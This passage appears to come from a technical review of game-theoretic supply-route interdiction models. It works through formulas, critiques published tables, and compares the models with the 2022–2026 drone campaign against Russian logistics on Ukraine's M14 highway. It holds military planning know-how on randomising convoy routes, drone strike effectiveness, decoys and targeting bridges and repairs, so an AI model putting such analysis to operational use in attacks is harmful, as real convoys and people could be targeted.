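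At equilibrium, the interdictor strikes each road half the time, the supplier takes the north road on one run in four, and the average cost is 5.5.

### Shortest paths and knapsacks

A shortest-path problem gives every arc a length and asks for the route with the smallest total. The supplier's best response has exactly this form. If the interdictor strikes arc e with an overall probability of s(e), the arc adds

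T(e) + P(e)·s(e)

to the average cost of any route that uses it, and the supplier needs the route for which these lengths add up to the least. Only the probability for each arc matters, and not which arcs the interdictor strikes together, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. In the example, both roads have a length of 5.5 at equilibrium. If the interdictor struck the bridge 80 per cent of the time, the north road would have a length of 6.4 and the south road 5.2, and the supplier should go south.

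Dijkstra's algorithm, from 1959, solves such problems by working outwards from the start and always extending the shortest route found so far. A later algorithm, A*, saves work by searching promising directions first. It chooses them using an estimate of the remaining distance that is never too high, such as the straight-line distance to the destination. The penalties can only make a route longer, so the straight-line distance is still never too high. Planners can also use their own routing software, for instance to rule out turns that a large truck cannot make.

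*Safe Navigation* (Zimmer, 2025), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, applies the same two algorithms to a threat that does not react. It assigns each stretch of road a risk, using crime data from Oakland and Cleveland in place of data on enemy activity. Both algorithms found safe routes, and A* was faster. One safe route is enough when risks are fixed, whereas the game usually requires several.

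The interdictor has to solve a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. Here the items are arcs, the weight of an arc is the cost C(e) of striking it, and the limit is the budget. An arc's value is its penalty times the probability that the vehicle uses it. In the example, the north road is worth 3 × 1/4 and the south road 1 × 3/4, so the interdictor has no reason to prefer either.

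The paper's formula for the value also includes the travel cost. This must be a mistake, because the vehicle incurs that cost whether or not the interdictor strikes. With the printed formula, the north road would be worth 1.75 and the south road 4.5, and the interdictor would always strike south. The paper's integer program for the same problem does not have this error.

Černý and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium is NP-hard by using a map with only one route. The supplier then has no choice to make, so the game reduces to the interdictor's knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. This is one of the easier NP-hard problems in practice. If strike costs are whole numbers, a program can go through the arcs one at a time and record the best selection for every budget up to the limit. With 158,676 arcs and a budget of 6, that takes about a million steps. If every strike costs the same, the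 interdictor takes the most valuable arcs until the budget runs out.

Unlike in the cargo game, the double oracle method therefore has two well-understood problems to solve in each round.

### Two runs in California and one in Ukraine

Černý and colleagues tested the game on three road networks from OpenStreetMap, with a supply run on each. The first run goes from the Miramar air station in southern California to Carlsbad, either along a major highway with many elevated sections or on smaller roads beside it. The second goes from Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad, across a much larger but sparser network where highways between small towns form bottlenecks. Both come from a logistics model based on Marine Corps training and provided by the Office of Naval Research. The third imitates supply runs from Kramatorsk to Niu-York in eastern Ukraine.

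An ordinary arc has a penalty of 1, and a bridge or similar raised structure has a penalty of 3. Strikes cost more near the start and the release point. Costs range from about 1 to about B + 2, where B is the interdictor's budget, so the arcs closest to either end always cost more than the whole budget. An arc halfway up the scale costs about 2 when the budget is 1 and more than 4 when it is 6, so raising the budget from 1 to 6 does not allow six times as many strikes everywhere.

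The table shows the solution times in seconds for each interdiction budget.

| Run | Nodes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Miramar to Carlsbad** | 10,440 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 8.8 |
| **Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad** | 56,410 | 20.1 | 24.5 | 44.3 | 43.7 | 71.5 | 84.1 |
| **Kramatorsk to Niu-York** | 5,730 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

At a budget of 6, the method needed 99 rounds for the Miramar run, 140 for the Twentynine Palms run and 49 for the Ukrainian run. The running times come from a server processor, so they do not show how long a handheld device would take. However, the programs were in Python, and Černý and colleagues had not optimised them.

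### How many vehicles get through

The paper compares routes by throughput, the probability that the vehicle survives its run. The vehicle has a 0.8 probability of surviving a strike on an ordinary arc and a 0.5 probability of surviving a strike on a bridge. Throughput is the product of these probabilities over all the strikes the vehicle meets. The paper's formula multiplies the probabilities of destruction instead, which would give a vehicle that met one ordinary strike a 0.2 chance of survival rather than 0.8. The results for fixed routes show that the calculations used the correct product.

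From Miramar, the fastest route has 54 arcs, of which 15 are bridges. An interdictor with a budget of 6 that knows the route can strike five of the bridges, and

0.5⁵ = 0.03125,

which is the published 3.12 per cent. On the fastest route from Twentynine Palms it can strike six bridges, which leaves 1.56 per cent. On the fastest Ukrainian route it can make two ordinary strikes and three on bridges, and 0.8² × 0.5³ is 8 per cent.

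Černý and colleagues also tested the best fixed route for a supplier that takes the enemy into account and avoids bridges where possible. From Miramar, this route meets three bridge strikes and one ordinary strike, for a throughput of 10 per cent. In Ukraine, it meets one bridge strike and four ordinary strikes, for a throughput of 20.48 per cent. From Twentynine Palms, no fixed route does better than the fastest one.

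| Throughput at a budget of 6 | Fastest route | Fixed route that allows for the enemy | Equilibrium, as published | Equilibrium, from strikes met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Miramar to Carlsbad** | 3.12% | 10% | 70% | 57% |
| **Twentynine Palms to Carlsbad** | 1.56% | 1.56% | 29% | 26% |
| **Kramatorsk to Niu-York** | 8% | 20.48% | 71% | 75% |

The last column gives the throughput recalculated from the paper's figures for how often a vehicle meets each combination of strikes. It should match the column before it, but it doesn't always. From Miramar, for example, 14 per cent of vehicles meet no strike and 86 per cent meet one on a bridge, so 14 + 43 = 57 per cent should survive, but the paper reports 70. It does not explain the difference. With the lower figure, randomising still improves on the fastest route by a factor of 18, instead of 22.

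Randomising helps because the interdictor can put its whole budget on a fixed route but has to divide it among several possible ones. In Ukraine, about half of all vehicles meet no strike, even at a budget of 6. From Twentynine Palms, bottlenecks leave few choices of route to randomise over. At a budget of 2, about 99 per cent of vehicles meet exactly one bridge strike, and at a budget of 6, 83 per cent meet two.

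The paper's text presents the Ukrainian result as slightly better than its tables show. According to the text, the vehicle avoids every strike more than half the time at all budgets, and never meets more than one ordinary strike and one on a bridge. In the tables, 49 per cent of vehicles avoid every strike at a budget of 5, and about 5 per cent meet four ordinary strikes at a budget of 6.

The comparison also assumes that the interdictor knows each fixed route exactly but knows only the odds of the randomised ones. This is reasonable for a fixed route that vehicles use every day, but it overstates the risk of one that a driver takes once. The paper doesn't test a supplier that picks at random among a few good roads, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the equilibrium odds and how much from varying the route at all.

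### A better plan for the wrong budget

The paper also tests each plan against interdictors with other budgets. The table gives the throughput in Ukraine.

| Supplier plans for | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Budget 1** | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| **Budget 2** | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| **Budget 3** | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
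| **Budget 4** | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| **Budget 5** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| **Budget 6** | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

As in the cargo game, a supplier does badly if it plans for an interdictor much weaker than the one it faces. A vehicle following the plan for a budget of 1 survives only 42 per cent of the time against a budget of 6. From Miramar, most of the risk comes from planning for a budget of 1, which gives a throughput of 0.50 against a budget of 2 and 0.38 against 6. With the plan for a budget of 2, throughput never falls below 0.69.

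In the last column, against a budget of 6, vehicles survive 80 per cent of the time under the plan for 5 but only 71 per cent under the plan for 6. The gap is wider on the run from Twentynine Palms, where the plan for 2 gives a throughput of 0.50 and the plan for 3 gives 0.38 against a budget of 3. This can happen because the supplier minimises travel cost plus penalties, while the tables show survival. It could not happen in the cargo game, whose tables show the payoff that the supplier maximises.

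Travel cost alone can produce such a gap. In the example of the north and south roads, both have an average cost of 5.5 against the interdictor's equilibrium strikes, but 75 per cent of vehicles survive on the north road and 90 per cent on the south road, which is slower. When the supplier chooses between the roads at the equilibrium odds, about 86 per cent of vehicles survive. If it always went south, 90 per cent would survive at the same average cost against those strikes, but the interdictor would soon learn to strike south every time. The Ukrainian plan for a budget of 5 may likewise make more use of slow, safe roads.

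The way strikes cluster can also produce a gap. Suppose that two roads take equally long. On one, the vehicle always meets one struck bridge, so the average penalty is 3 and the throughput is 50 per cent. On the other, it meets three struck bridges on 40 per cent of runs and none on the rest. The average penalty there is higher, at 3.6, but the throughput is

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5³ = 0.65.

Each further strike on the same vehicle adds a full penalty, although the first may already have destroyed it. Minimising the average penalty therefore makes the supplier too wary of roads where several strikes occur together.

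The paper does not list the travel costs and odds of individual routes, so readers cannot tell how much each effect contributes in Ukraine. Errors in the tables may also contribute. The plan for a budget of 6 has a throughput of 0.75 instead of 0.71 if it is calculated from the record of strikes met, which would reduce the gap from nine points to five. The result from Twentynine Palms is harder to attribute to an error, because the throughput of the plan for a budget of 3 is between 0.38 and 0.40 in both sets of figures.

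### Why survival is harder to plan for

If the supplier knew where the strikes were, it could use an ordinary shortest-path search to find the route with the best chance of survival. As in the Kolkata chase, logarithms turn the product of survival chances into a sum, so each strike can add a length of −ln 0.8 = 0.22 on an ordinary arc or −ln 0.5 = 0.69 on a bridge. These lengths are in the ratio 1 to 3.1, close to the 1 to 3 ratio of the penalties. The route with the lowest penalty is therefore very nearly the safest when the strikes are known and travel cost is ignored.

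Choosing a route becomes hard when the supplier knows only the odds of attack. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for an intruder crossing a network where a defender has placed sensors. It shows that, in general, no set of arc lengths can represent the intruder's average chance of escape. Its example has two stages with two branches each, like the route with upper and lower roads in *Layered Graph Security Games*. Finding the intruder's best response is NP-hard even when the intruder needs only one route and the defender randomizes over a short list of sensor plans. A route planner that used throughput as its payoff would face the same difficulty and lose the quick search that lets it handle 56,410 nodes.

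Averaging the logarithms turns the problem back into a shortest-path problem, but the search then finds the route with the highest geometric mean of the survival chances instead of the highest ordinary average. In the example with clustered strikes, the geometric mean is 0.50 on the first road and about 0.44 on the second, so the first road ranks higher even though the second has the higher ordinary average.

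Lin and colleagues use such searches only to propose routes, then calculate the exact average chance of escape on each and keep the best. In games small enough to solve in full, the defender's payoff under their method differed from the exact solution by less than half a per cent on average, after they put the payoffs on a common scale. The same approach could work for supply routes. A planner could keep the routes and strike plans the double oracle method already collected, calculate the true throughput for each pair, and solve that small game again for new odds. This would choose among the listed routes by survival, but it would not guarantee the best plan on the whole map.

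The existing plans do offer some protection against an interdictor that cares only about destroying the vehicle. A geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average, so a supplier with an average penalty of A has a throughput of at least

0.5^(A/3).

The interdictor's equilibrium strikes already bring the average penalty against the supplier's odds to within 0.1 of its maximum, so no other strikes within the budget can push throughput much below this floor. Based on the recorded strikes met at a budget of 6, the floor is about 68 per cent in Ukraine, 54 per cent from Miramar and 25 per cent from Twentynine Palms. The last column of the earlier table gives throughputs of 75, 57 and 26 per cent, so an interdictor that aimed at destruction instead of penalties could reduce them by only a few points.

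## Threat assumptions and the supply war in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

On the modelled run from Kramatorsk to Niu-York, the interdictor picks a few stretches of road before the vehicle leaves, and every other stretch is safe. The real threat there looks different. In early 2026, Ukrainian military sources reported that Russian forces in the direction of Kostiantynivka, which lies between the two towns, were patrolling supply roads with drones and prioritising the disruption of supply over combat. *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, includes these reports and urges Ukraine's partners to invest in air defence.

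### The M14 highway

The best-documented case is the M14, a road on the Russian side of the front that runs along the coast of the Sea of Azov. Russian forces long used it to drive to Crimea, out of reach of the drones that made movement near the front dangerous. Lynch and Molani (2026), in *Dispersion Will Not Save You*, a study from the Modern War Institute at West Point, date the change to April 2026, when Ukraine deployed large numbers of cheap, partly autonomous attack drones with a range of up to 200 kilometres. By late May, burnt-out vehicles and overturned trailers lay along the road.

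In *Ukraine's drone campaign is dismantling Russia's military supply network* (2026), ACLED, which compiles data on armed conflicts, recorded 361 Ukrainian attacks from January to June in a corridor around the road and the crossings into Crimea. It calls the road by its Russian name, R-280. There were 20 to 25 attacks a month at first, mostly on radars, air defences and depots, then 46 in March and 80 in April. Attacks on trucks, tankers and convoys rose from 11 in March to 30 in April. In June the campaign spread to bridges, railways and energy sites.

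Lynch and Molani argue that attack drones defeat dispersion, the practice of keeping vehicles apart so that one shell cannot hit several. Unguided artillery is inaccurate and damages whatever is near the point of impact, so it works best against a cluster. An attack drone carries its own sensor, steers to its target and usually destroys only one vehicle, however close the next one is. When drones are plentiful, their operators often strike whatever they find instead of waiting for a cluster.

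Suppose ten drones attack a convoy of 20 trucks. Each drone attacks a different truck and has a 50% chance of destroying it, so the convoy loses five trucks on average, whether the trucks drive close together or far apart. Spacing would help against a single shell that destroys five trucks driving close together, because it would cut the loss to one.

The argument is sound for drones that can find their targets, but the M14 is a poor test of it because much of the traffic there was not dispersed. *Ukraine's Logistics Targeting Raises Questions for Russia's Rear Defences*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes long, vulnerable convoys and traffic jams at a temporary bridge. Dispersing combat units also makes resupply more complex, according to the trade magazine European Security & Defence.

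Varying the route works only if the interdictor has to commit to a road before it finds the convoy. Suppose there are two equally good roads and a drone searches one. If that road is empty, the drone has a chance r of reaching the other in time. A supplier that picks its road at random then gets through with probability (1 − r)/2, which is a half if the drone cannot switch roads and a tenth if r = 0.8.

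### Arcs, patrols and areas

By June the M14 campaign included every kind of threat in the models. A damaged bridge corresponds to a struck arc, while the drones over the trucks behave more like patrols. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wrapped the occupied south in three layers of drones* (2026) divides these drones by distance. Quadcopters patrol near the front, drones with some artificial intelligence cover the main truck routes, and larger ones attack headquarters and other valuable targets. A single strike budget for the whole map cannot represent these layers, because the danger on a stretch of road depends on which drones can reach it.

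A layered graph can represent a patrol that searches one road and then another, but many patrols make the graph very large. ACLED cites reports of about ten Ukrainian drone units working against the supply network. If one player controlled ten patrols on a map of 25 places, each layer would need 25¹⁰ combined positions, or about 95 trillion.

An area threat takes much less computation to model. In Boidot, Marzuoli and Feron's *A Complete framework for ambush avoidance in realistic environments* (2014), the interdictor sets one ambush that covers a group of nodes, and the damage depends on the location. The convoy's strategy is the probability of using each road, and the interdictor's is the probability of choosing each area. The game therefore grows with the number of roads and areas instead of the number of routes. The model is limited to one ambush and one stage, so neither side can change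 its plan on the way.

The supplier's best mix of routes can depend on whether the interdictor attacks an arc or an area. Suppose three equally good roads lead to the front and the interdictor can stop traffic on one. The supplier should use each road a third of the time, and two thirds of its convoys will arrive. Now suppose roads A and B run so close together that one drone unit covers both. The supplier should treat them as a single road, sending half its convoys that way and half by road C, and half will arrive. If it still used all three roads equally, the interdictor would always cover A and B, and only a third would arrive. A bypass a few kilometres from the highway may therefore not help the supplier. When Russia moved military traffic to secondary roads in May and June, Ukrainian forces struck the bypasses too.

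### Hit rates and budgets

In the layered-graph game, a convoy that meets a patrol is always lost, while the single-vehicle planner's survival figures allow for misses. The evidence from Ukraine supports treating hits as uncertain but does not supply the probabilities. ACLED counts attacks but not journeys or losses. According to Euromaidan Press, hundreds of Russian trucks a day used the southern routes. At only 200 a day, trucks would have made about 6,000 journeys in April, against 30 recorded attacks on vehicles, or one recorded attack for every 200 journeys. This is not a loss rate, because one record may cover several vehicles and some attacks are not publicly recorded.

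Attacks may also stop traffic while most trucks are still getting through. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones now reach so deep that Russia closed its main highway*, the closure was reportedly a response to near-daily strikes on supply trucks, and RUSI adds that private hauliers were struggling to insure their vehicles. A payoff that counts only intercepted runs therefore omits the effect of runs that are never attempted.

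Allowing for misses makes Washburn and Wood's game no harder to solve, because a maximum flow still gives the answer. But if misses are allowed in a game where a vehicle may meet several strikes and the payoff is its chance of surviving them all, finding the best route is NP-hard.

Budgets are even less certain than hit rates. A planner who estimated the interdictor's budget from the attacks of January and February would have faced more than three times as many attacks in April. ACLED also reports that Ukraine mainly used drones costing less than 50,000 dollars, compared with about 2 million for a Storm Shadow cruise missile, so the price of one missile buys at least 40 drones. In the notation of the models, C(e), the cost of striking an arc, had fallen sharply.

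Dahan's inspection game already lets each side be unsure of the other's resources. The route planner of Černý and colleagues could do the same with little extra computation. If the supplier assigns a probability to each possible interdictor budget, its best response is still a shortest path, with the strike probabilities averaged over the budgets. The interdictor's knapsack calculation already finds the best strikes for every budget up to the limit, so one pass would cover all of them. This requires strike costs that do not depend on the budget, unlike those in the published tests.

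Real attackers also use part of their budget to make later strikes easier. ACLED interprets the early attacks on radars and air defences as preparation for the attacks on vehicles, and expects the campaign to slow if Russia rebuilds those defences. In the closest model, by Atkinson and colleagues, each side invests in sensors or stealth before the game begins, but neither invests further once the runs have started.

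### A campaign in which both sides learn

If nothing carries over from one run to the next, a long campaign is the same game played many times. The supplier can choose routes with the same equilibrium odds every day, and an interdictor that studies a year of past routes learns only those odds, which are safe to reveal. Watling and Horne (2024) warn in *Assuring the Tactical Sustainment of Land Forces on the Modern Battlefield* that supplies come from known places of origin, so an enemy can study the traffic for patterns and use them to choose targets. Random routes solve part of this problem by removing the pattern between the origin and the destination. They do not hide the origin, but the route planner already assumes that the interdictor knows it.

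On the M14, each side's earlier moves greatly affected what happened later. In mid-May, Russia closed the highway to military traffic, escorted convoys and restricted when vehicles could move, and the number of attacks fell. The weekly number then rose from 25 to 42 between late May and early June, and the targets changed. As supplies moved to the railways, so did the attacks, and in July they spread to ships, with at least 200 vessels attacked in 25 days. The two sides were changing the network itself, which no one-run equilibrium allows for. *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders* treats traffic as a process that does not respond to attacks, so it would at best describe the first weeks.

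*On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* models one part of this adaptation. The interdictor begins with an incomplete map. In each round it blocks the k roads that matter most on its current map, watches which route the traveller takes, and adds the roads on that route to the map with their exact travel times. A greedy traveller always takes the quickest open route, which reveals its best roads early. A strategic traveller considers what each trip will reveal and may take a slower road now to keep a better one secret, but this requires planning a whole series of routes together.

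The model's interdictor learns about a road only when somebody uses it. In southern Ukraine, both sides could also watch new crossings being built. Temporary bridges at two crossings came under fire within days of construction, although another new route, along the Arabat Spit, had not been attacked as of early July. A campaign can also last much longer than the time horizon of any of the models. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* describes 22 months of operations against Pokrovsk, in which Russian forces systematically disrupted the defenders' main supply routes.

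### What each side sees and what it gets wrong

The order of moves depends on the target. The leader-follower models suit attacks on bridges, where the interdictor moves first. With a camera drone, the interdictor sees the truck before choosing whether to attack. Both orders can therefore occur on the same road in one campaign. The pursuit game of Kumar and colleagues allows for such sightings, but its strategies must cover every combination of positions instead of a single path.

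A supplier that sees every strike can also choose the wrong road if it misjudges travel times. In *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games* (2026), the supplier sees which roads the interdictor has attacked but relies on learned estimates of how long each one takes. The interdictor knows both the true times and the estimates. Suppose road A takes 4 hours, road B takes 5, and a strike adds 3. A supplier with correct figures never needs more than 5 hours. If it wrongly believes that A takes 9 hours, the interdictor strikes B. The supplier compares 8 hours with 9 and stays on B, which takes 8 hours when A would have taken 4.

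Errors like this complicate the mathematics. Israeli and Wood could combine the two sides' problems into one program because both sides measured the trip by the same travel time. Here the sides use different times, so the program also needs conditions to ensure that the chosen route is the quickest by the supplier's own estimates. *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary* (2023) goes further and considers an opponent that does not reliably choose its best path. Its hardness proof builds a game in which the defender can avoid all losses exactly when a set-covering puzzle has a solution.

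Deception is meant to cause such errors. Lynch and Molani distinguish mimicry, which makes a valuable vehicle look ordinary, from decoys, which add false targets. They expect mimicry to lose its value as the number of munitions approaches the number of targets, but still recommend decoys. For example, if one of ten identical-looking trucks carries the valuable load, two drones that never miss have a 20 per cent chance of destroying it, and nine have a 90 per cent chance. Adding ten convincing decoys would reduce the nine drones' chance to 45 per cent.

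Decoys take up road space that real supply trucks need. The survey *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021) describes a similar problem in computer networks, where defenders send dummy data to waste an attacker's effort. The dummy data can delay real traffic, and the sender must divide limited capacity between the two. The survey describes a model that uses a two-stage game to find the right balance. A supplier whose trucks are already queuing at a temporary bridge would have little room for decoys.

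A supplier can also hide its destination by taking a route that could lead to any of several places. *A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception* (2019) simulates this over 40 stages, with a pursuer that revises its beliefs as it watches. The ambiguous path confused the pursuer at first, but the pursuer identified the true target soon after the evader turned towards it, and finished close to the evader. Pursuers that waited for certainty before acting also finished close, but at a much higher cost. This suggests that in a supply game, concealing the destination helps mainly before the last fork in the road. Solving such a game requires tracking the pursuer's beliefs as well as both players' positions.

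### Repair and escorts

In *Contested Route Planning*, the effect of a strike lasts for the whole run, which is reasonable for a trip of a few hours. But over a campaign, crews repair bridges and the interdictor attacks the repairs. In December 2025, Russian forces struck a bridge near Mayaky in Odesa Oblast. A Ukrainian defence adviser said the munitions they used could not have destroyed it, and the Institute for the Study of War infers that the strikes aimed to impede traffic and repairs. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics* describes a video of a drone attacking mechanics as they try to recover a damaged vehicle.

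Durbin's 1966 program includes repair times, but it treats each repair as certain and complete. RUSI notes that the temporary bridges on the Crimean route could not take heavy axle loads, so a repaired arc may reopen only to some vehicles. A full game with repair would have to track the condition of every crossing. Even if each bridge could only be open or closed, twenty bridges would have 1,048,576 combinations, and the planner would need a strategy for each.

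Escorts have been part of the subject since the convoy-routing game of 1953, which assigned them along with the ships. A route planner could represent them as a lower penalty P(e) on the roads the convoy takes, with fewer escorts left for other roads. The size of the reduction is hard to estimate. Attacks on the M14 fell when escorts began, but Russia closed the road to military traffic in the same weeks, so the effect of the escorts cannot be separated from that of the closure. RUSI judged that the mobile teams sent to shoot down drones along the highway did not appear particularly effective.

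### Deliveries without drivers

Several accounts from 2025 and 2026 recommend delivering supplies without people. *Moving With Less Exposure*, the last paper in a University of Arkansas series, proposes a distribution network that runs continuously without a human in every vehicle. It is an advocacy paper, and earlier papers in the series promote related technology. The podcast *Contested Logistics and the "Last Unmanned Mile"* (Garvey, Lwin and colleagues, 2026) discusses a possible Pacific war in which the United States could not count on safe access to its depots and supply lines. One speaker, David Tuttle, represents Rune Technologies, which sells military logistics software.

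Ground robots lower the supplier's loss from a strike, but the interdictor can still attack them. The Institute for the Study of War reports that ground robots became instrumental in supplying isolated Ukrainian troops, and that Russian drone operators then hunted them. In the earlier example, the north road has a travel cost of 4 and a strike penalty of 3, and the south road has 5 and 1. If both penalties fell to a quarter of those values, the north road would cost at most 4.75, less than the south road's 5 without a strike. The supplier would then go north every time, and the interdictor would strike there every time.

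That is right only if the penalty represents the driver and the vehicle. The troops still need the cargo, and a robot destroyed on the north road delivers none of it. A planner therefore has to separate the vehicle's value from the load's before reducing the penalty.

CSIS's *Power Projection and the Logistics of Modern War* (2025), which draws lessons from Ukraine and the Middle East, puts more weight on quantity. It reports growing recognition that a long war needs larger stockpiles or the ability to increase supply rapidly, and that surveillance and long-range weapons now threaten the movement of forces. CSIS is a Washington research institute whose donors include defence companies. Stockpiles matter to the models because forces with supplies in reserve can wait for a safer day to resupply, and a game about one urgent run does not include that option.

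### Interests that are not exactly opposed

RUSI thinks that Ukraine could probably disable the Kerch Bridge, which links Crimea to Russia, but that doing so might weaken its allies' support and provoke a serious escalation. If so, the interdictor would let some goods through to avoid these consequences, rather than simply trying to minimise deliveries.

Costs of this kind need not make the game harder. *Probability Distributions on Partially Ordered Sets and Network Interdiction Games* (2018) gives the supplier a transport cost for every unit it sends, and the interdictor a cost for every arc it strikes, with no limit on the number of strikes. Suppose D is the amount delivered, T the supplier's transport cost and K the interdictor's strike cost. If the supplier values each delivered unit at a, and the interdictor values each unit it stops at b, the supplier can be treated as maximising,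 and the interdictor as minimising, the single quantity

D − T/a + K/b.

The interdictor cannot affect the supplier's cost, T, and the supplier cannot affect the interdictor's cost, K, so including the other side's cost in each player's payoff does not change either player's best choice. The game therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. *Security Games in Network Flow Problems* (2016) uses this equivalence to solve the game by linear programming, whereas no fast method is known for solving two-player games in general.

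In the game of two roads and one block, suppose a strike on road A, the good road, carries a political penalty for the interdictor equal to one delivered unit. The supplier then takes A half the time instead of a quarter. The interdictor still blocks A three times in four, and the average delivery remains 3/4 of a unit. Once the penalty exceeds 3 units, the interdictor never strikes A and the supplier sends everything along it.

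The method fails when a penalty depends on both sides' choices together. For example, an interdictor that wants to spare civilian traffic incurs a penalty only if it hits a road while civilians are using it. There is then no single quantity that one side tries to maximise and the other to minimise.

### More than two sides

Each side in southern Ukraine has several players. Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Soldiers Join Strike on Russian Logistics* reports that military intelligence drone crews took part in the strikes on the land corridor, though its account rests on the service's own statements. Suppose two crews each watch one of three exits and stop every convoy that uses it. If they coordinate, they stop two thirds of the convoys. If each picks an exit independently at random, they sometimes choose the same one and stop only five ninths.

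Sreekumaran (2015), in *Multi-Agent Decentralized Network Interdiction Games*, studies a looser arrangement in which several interdictors share a network and each tries to lengthen its own opponent's route. The work bounds how much they can lose by failing to coordinate. Lemke's algorithm, a standard procedure, finds an equilibrium when the interdictors can add any amount of delay. For cases where each arc is either attacked or left alone, the work offers heuristics in which the interdictors take turns improving their plans.

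Third parties can also affect attacks and supply deliveries. On 1 February 2026, SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service, whose terminals Russian forces had been fitting to drones. The Institute for the Study of War reported that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to attack supplies at long range. On the Ukrainian side, insurers made it harder to send private trucks. None of the supply games above includes such a third party, although a modeller could treat its decision as a random event, like the attack scenarios in the sealift models.

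### The models side by side

The table compares the main models on these assumptions. Where a model has an interdiction budget, both sides know it.

| Model | Threat | Runs and repair | What each side sees | Interests and sides | Work to solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Contested Route Planning* | Struck arcs, with a penalty for each | One run, no repair | Neither sees the other's choice | Two sides, opposed | NP-hard, but under 90 seconds on 56,410 nodes |
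| *Contested Logistics* | Struck arcs, certain loss | One operation, no repair | Supplier sees strikes before loading | Two sides, opposed | Seconds to hours on grids of 25 to 49 places |
| *Layered Graph Security Games* | Moving patrol, certain capture | One run | Neither sees the other's choice | Two sides, opposed | NP-hard, up to about an hour on 721 nodes |
| Washburn and Wood | Inspected arc, uncertain detection | One run | Neither sees the other's choice | Two sides, opposed | One maximum flow |
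| Boidot and colleagues | Ambush area, damage varies by place | One run | Neither sees the other's choice | Two sides, opposed | Grows with roads and areas, not routes |
| Durbin | Struck arcs, certain loss | Several days, with repair | Supplier sees all damage | Two sides, opposed | Quick, but can miss the best strikes |
| *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders* | Blocked arcs | Many rounds | Interdictor learns roads from their use | Two sides, opposed | Supplier plans a series of routes together |
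| *Decision-Focused Learning* | Arcs with added cost | One run | Supplier sees strikes but misjudges roads | Two sides, with different cost figures | Extra conditions on the supplier's choice |
| *Probability Distributions* | Struck arcs, certain loss | One shipment | Neither sees the other's choice | Two sides, each with its own costs | Linear programming |
| Sreekumaran | Arcs with added length | One run | Travellers respond to the delays | Several interdictors | Lemke's algorithm or heuristics |

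### The case for a simple game

Černý and colleagues defend their route planner mainly by citing its large gains in throughput over a fixed route, though they measured these gains only against the threat in their model. They also present the planner as a stress test that exposes dependence on a single link. Frequent replanning partly accounts for changes in the network, since each run can start from the latest map.

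Choosing routes at random can still protect convoys when the model assumes the wrong threat. In the three-road example, a supplier that planned for strikes on arcs but faced an area threat got a third of its convoys through. It would have got half through if it had chosen routes with the correct odds, but none if it had used a fixed route that the interdictor knew. With two roads and a drone that can usually search both, random choice still gives a convoy one chance in ten of getting through instead of none.

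Randomising supply routes requires a second road that the same threat does not cover. ACLED expected that a successful attack on the new Arabat Spit route would leave Russia with few ways into Crimea other than the detour through Armiansk and Perekop, which is longer, more expensive and predictable. If only that road remained, the planner could not vary the route.
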